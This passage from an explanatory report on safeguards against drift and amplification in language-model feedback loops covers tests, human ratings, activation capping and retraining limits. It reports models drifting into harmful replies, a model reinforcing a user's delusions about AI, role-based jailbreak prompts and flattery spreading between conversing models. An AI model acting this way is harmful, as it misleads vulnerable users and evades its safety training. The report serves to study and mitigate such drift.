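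Self-review did little damage mainly because the model usually kept its correct answers when the reviewer wrongly rejected them. It did so in 15 of 18 cases, and the three answers it changed all became wrong. A model that follows feedback more readily could lose many more correct answers with the same reviewer.

### Tests, proof checkers and human ratings

A program that checks the output directly provides feedback that doesn't depend on any model's judgment. Unit tests do this for code, and proof checkers do it for mathematics. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, however convincing it sounds. Most of the effort goes into specifying what to check. Tests can miss a requirement, as a test of speed alone would have in Woolf's experiment, and a proof checker can't determine whether the formal statement is the one someone meant to prove.

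Human ratings can cover qualities that no program can check, but they are expensive. Pan and colleagues paid annotators $25 an hour and had three people rate each of 943 essays, for a total of about 2,800 ratings. If each rating took ten minutes, the total cost would be nearly $12,000. By comparison, a round of revision in Hammar and colleagues' coding experiment cost a cent or less.

Persuasion has no quick test like a unit test for code, because the only direct check is whether readers change their minds, and measuring that can take thousands of participants. Style is hard to test because readers can disagree about what is better even after careful reading. A program can still check for side effects by counting words, and a person can do so by comparing each claim with its source. These checks don't measure persuasion, but a writer can use them to reject a version that became more forceful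 by dropping "may".

### Capping a model's activations

Someone who runs the model can also limit drift inside it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates its usual helpful character, the Assistant, from other characters it can play. They used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Each model played 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and answered 1,200 prompts in each role. It also answered the same questions as itself. A judge model removed answers that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for each role. The axis is the difference between two averages:

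v = average activation as the Assistant − average activation across the roles

As a check, the researchers looked for the direction along which the roles varied most, without using the Assistant's answers. This direction was close to the axis, with cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. Anthropic describes the Assistant end as closely associated with helpful, professional human characters.

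To measure drift, the researchers projected the activations h of each reply onto the axis v. The projection ⟨h, v⟩ is lower when the model is further from its usual character. They tracked it in conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. It stayed in the Assistant's range when users wanted help with code or writing, but fell when they described emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. A lower projection in one reply also correlated with more harmful answers in the next (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

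The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what it has just read than on where it was before. In one conversation, a few practical questions brought Qwen back towards the Assistant end. When two copies talk, the latest message comes from a copy that may be drifting too, so it may never provide a similar correction.

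When the researchers pushed activations far from the Assistant end, the models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. This style resembles the bliss pattern, but the link is a guess because the study didn't include Claude or any conversations between copies of a model.

Activation capping stops the projection from falling below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min( ⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0 )

The vector v has length 1. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2 units of v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of projections across a large sample of Assistant and role-play answers, which is about the Assistant's average projection. The researchers applied the formula to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

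Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that try to get past a model's safety training by giving it a harmful role. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These prompts originally worked 65–89% of the time, so about a quarter to a third would still work after a cut of that size. The reduction may also be overstated, because the researchers used the same prompts and tests to choose the best settings.

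They then replayed several conversations that had gone wrong. In one, Qwen had told a user with delusions about AI, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." With capping, it responded more cautiously and didn't reinforce the delusion. But the user's messages were fixed in advance, so the replay couldn't show how the conversation would have developed if the user had reacted to the new replies.

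*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set in English do not transfer to other languages, so each language may need its own threshold. Lu and colleagues did not test frontier or reasoning models.

Capping would probably do little to limit drift in the bicycle-lane paragraph, because requests for editing were among the messages that kept models close to the Assistant end, and a model can exaggerate a claim without leaving its usual character.

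### Limits in training

When a loop retrains the model, the best-supported way to limit amplification is to start each cycle from the original model. In Roe and colleagues' repeated preference training, this removed most of the growth. However, the new model loses the effects of training in earlier cycles, except those that survive in the generated data. Restarting also can't remove biases that the original model already had.

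Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and its strength is β. In theory, if training rewards one answer over another by r, the penalty lets the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities change by r/β. What happens over k cycles depends on the reference:

reference is the previous cycle's model: total change = k·r/β

reference is always the original model: total change = r/β

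If the reference moves, doubling β halves each step, but the model still drifts just as far in twice as many cycles. A fixed reference limits the total drift as long as the reward doesn't grow. Roe and colleagues used a moving reference and didn't test a fixed one with continued training, so only theory supports this safeguard so far.

Keeping human data in the training set should also limit amplification. Let y be how far a trait in the training data exceeds its level in human text. Suppose that each model exaggerates the trait by c and that a share h of the next training set is human text. Then

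y(t+1) = (1 − h)·( y(t) + c )

which settles at c·(1 − h)/h. With no human text, the trait grows without limit. With 10% it settles at 9c, and with 50% at c. This is a simplified calculation, since real models don't exaggerate by a constant amount. The evidence that human data helps comes from experiments on model collapse, not amplification. The main cost is collecting human text and making sure that it really is human.

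### Matching the safeguard to the loop

| Kind of loop | Most suitable safeguard | Evidence | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Keep the best tested version and stop at a threshold | Tested in a loop | Tests can miss requirements |
| An agent's notes | Small additions that a program merges | Tested in a loop | Long notes, and mistakes persist |
| Prose rewriting | Few rounds, the original text in every prompt, and a fresh judge | Only parts tested | No cheap measure of real quality |
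| Dialogue with a goal | Regular reminders | Tested in short dialogues | Drift can resume |
| Free conversation between copies | An option to leave | Tested with Claude Opus 4 | Shorter conversations |
| Repeated preference training | Restart from the original model | Tested with a small model | Loses later learning |
| Repeated training on generated text | Keep the original human data | Tested for collapse, theory for amplification | Human text is hard to identify |
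| Search that finds the model's own articles | Leave those articles out | No collapse without them in simulations | Authorship is hard to trace |

When different models converse, the choice of partner may also help limit drift, because Ko and Geiping found that some models influence their partners much more strongly than others. But a partner can pass on its own habits, including flattery, so this could replace one kind of drift with another.

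The person writing about bicycle lanes could stop after two or three rounds, include the original paragraph each time with an instruction to preserve its level of certainty, and save every version. A fresh model from another company could then compare the versions with the original, and the writer could check the claims in the chosen version before publishing it.
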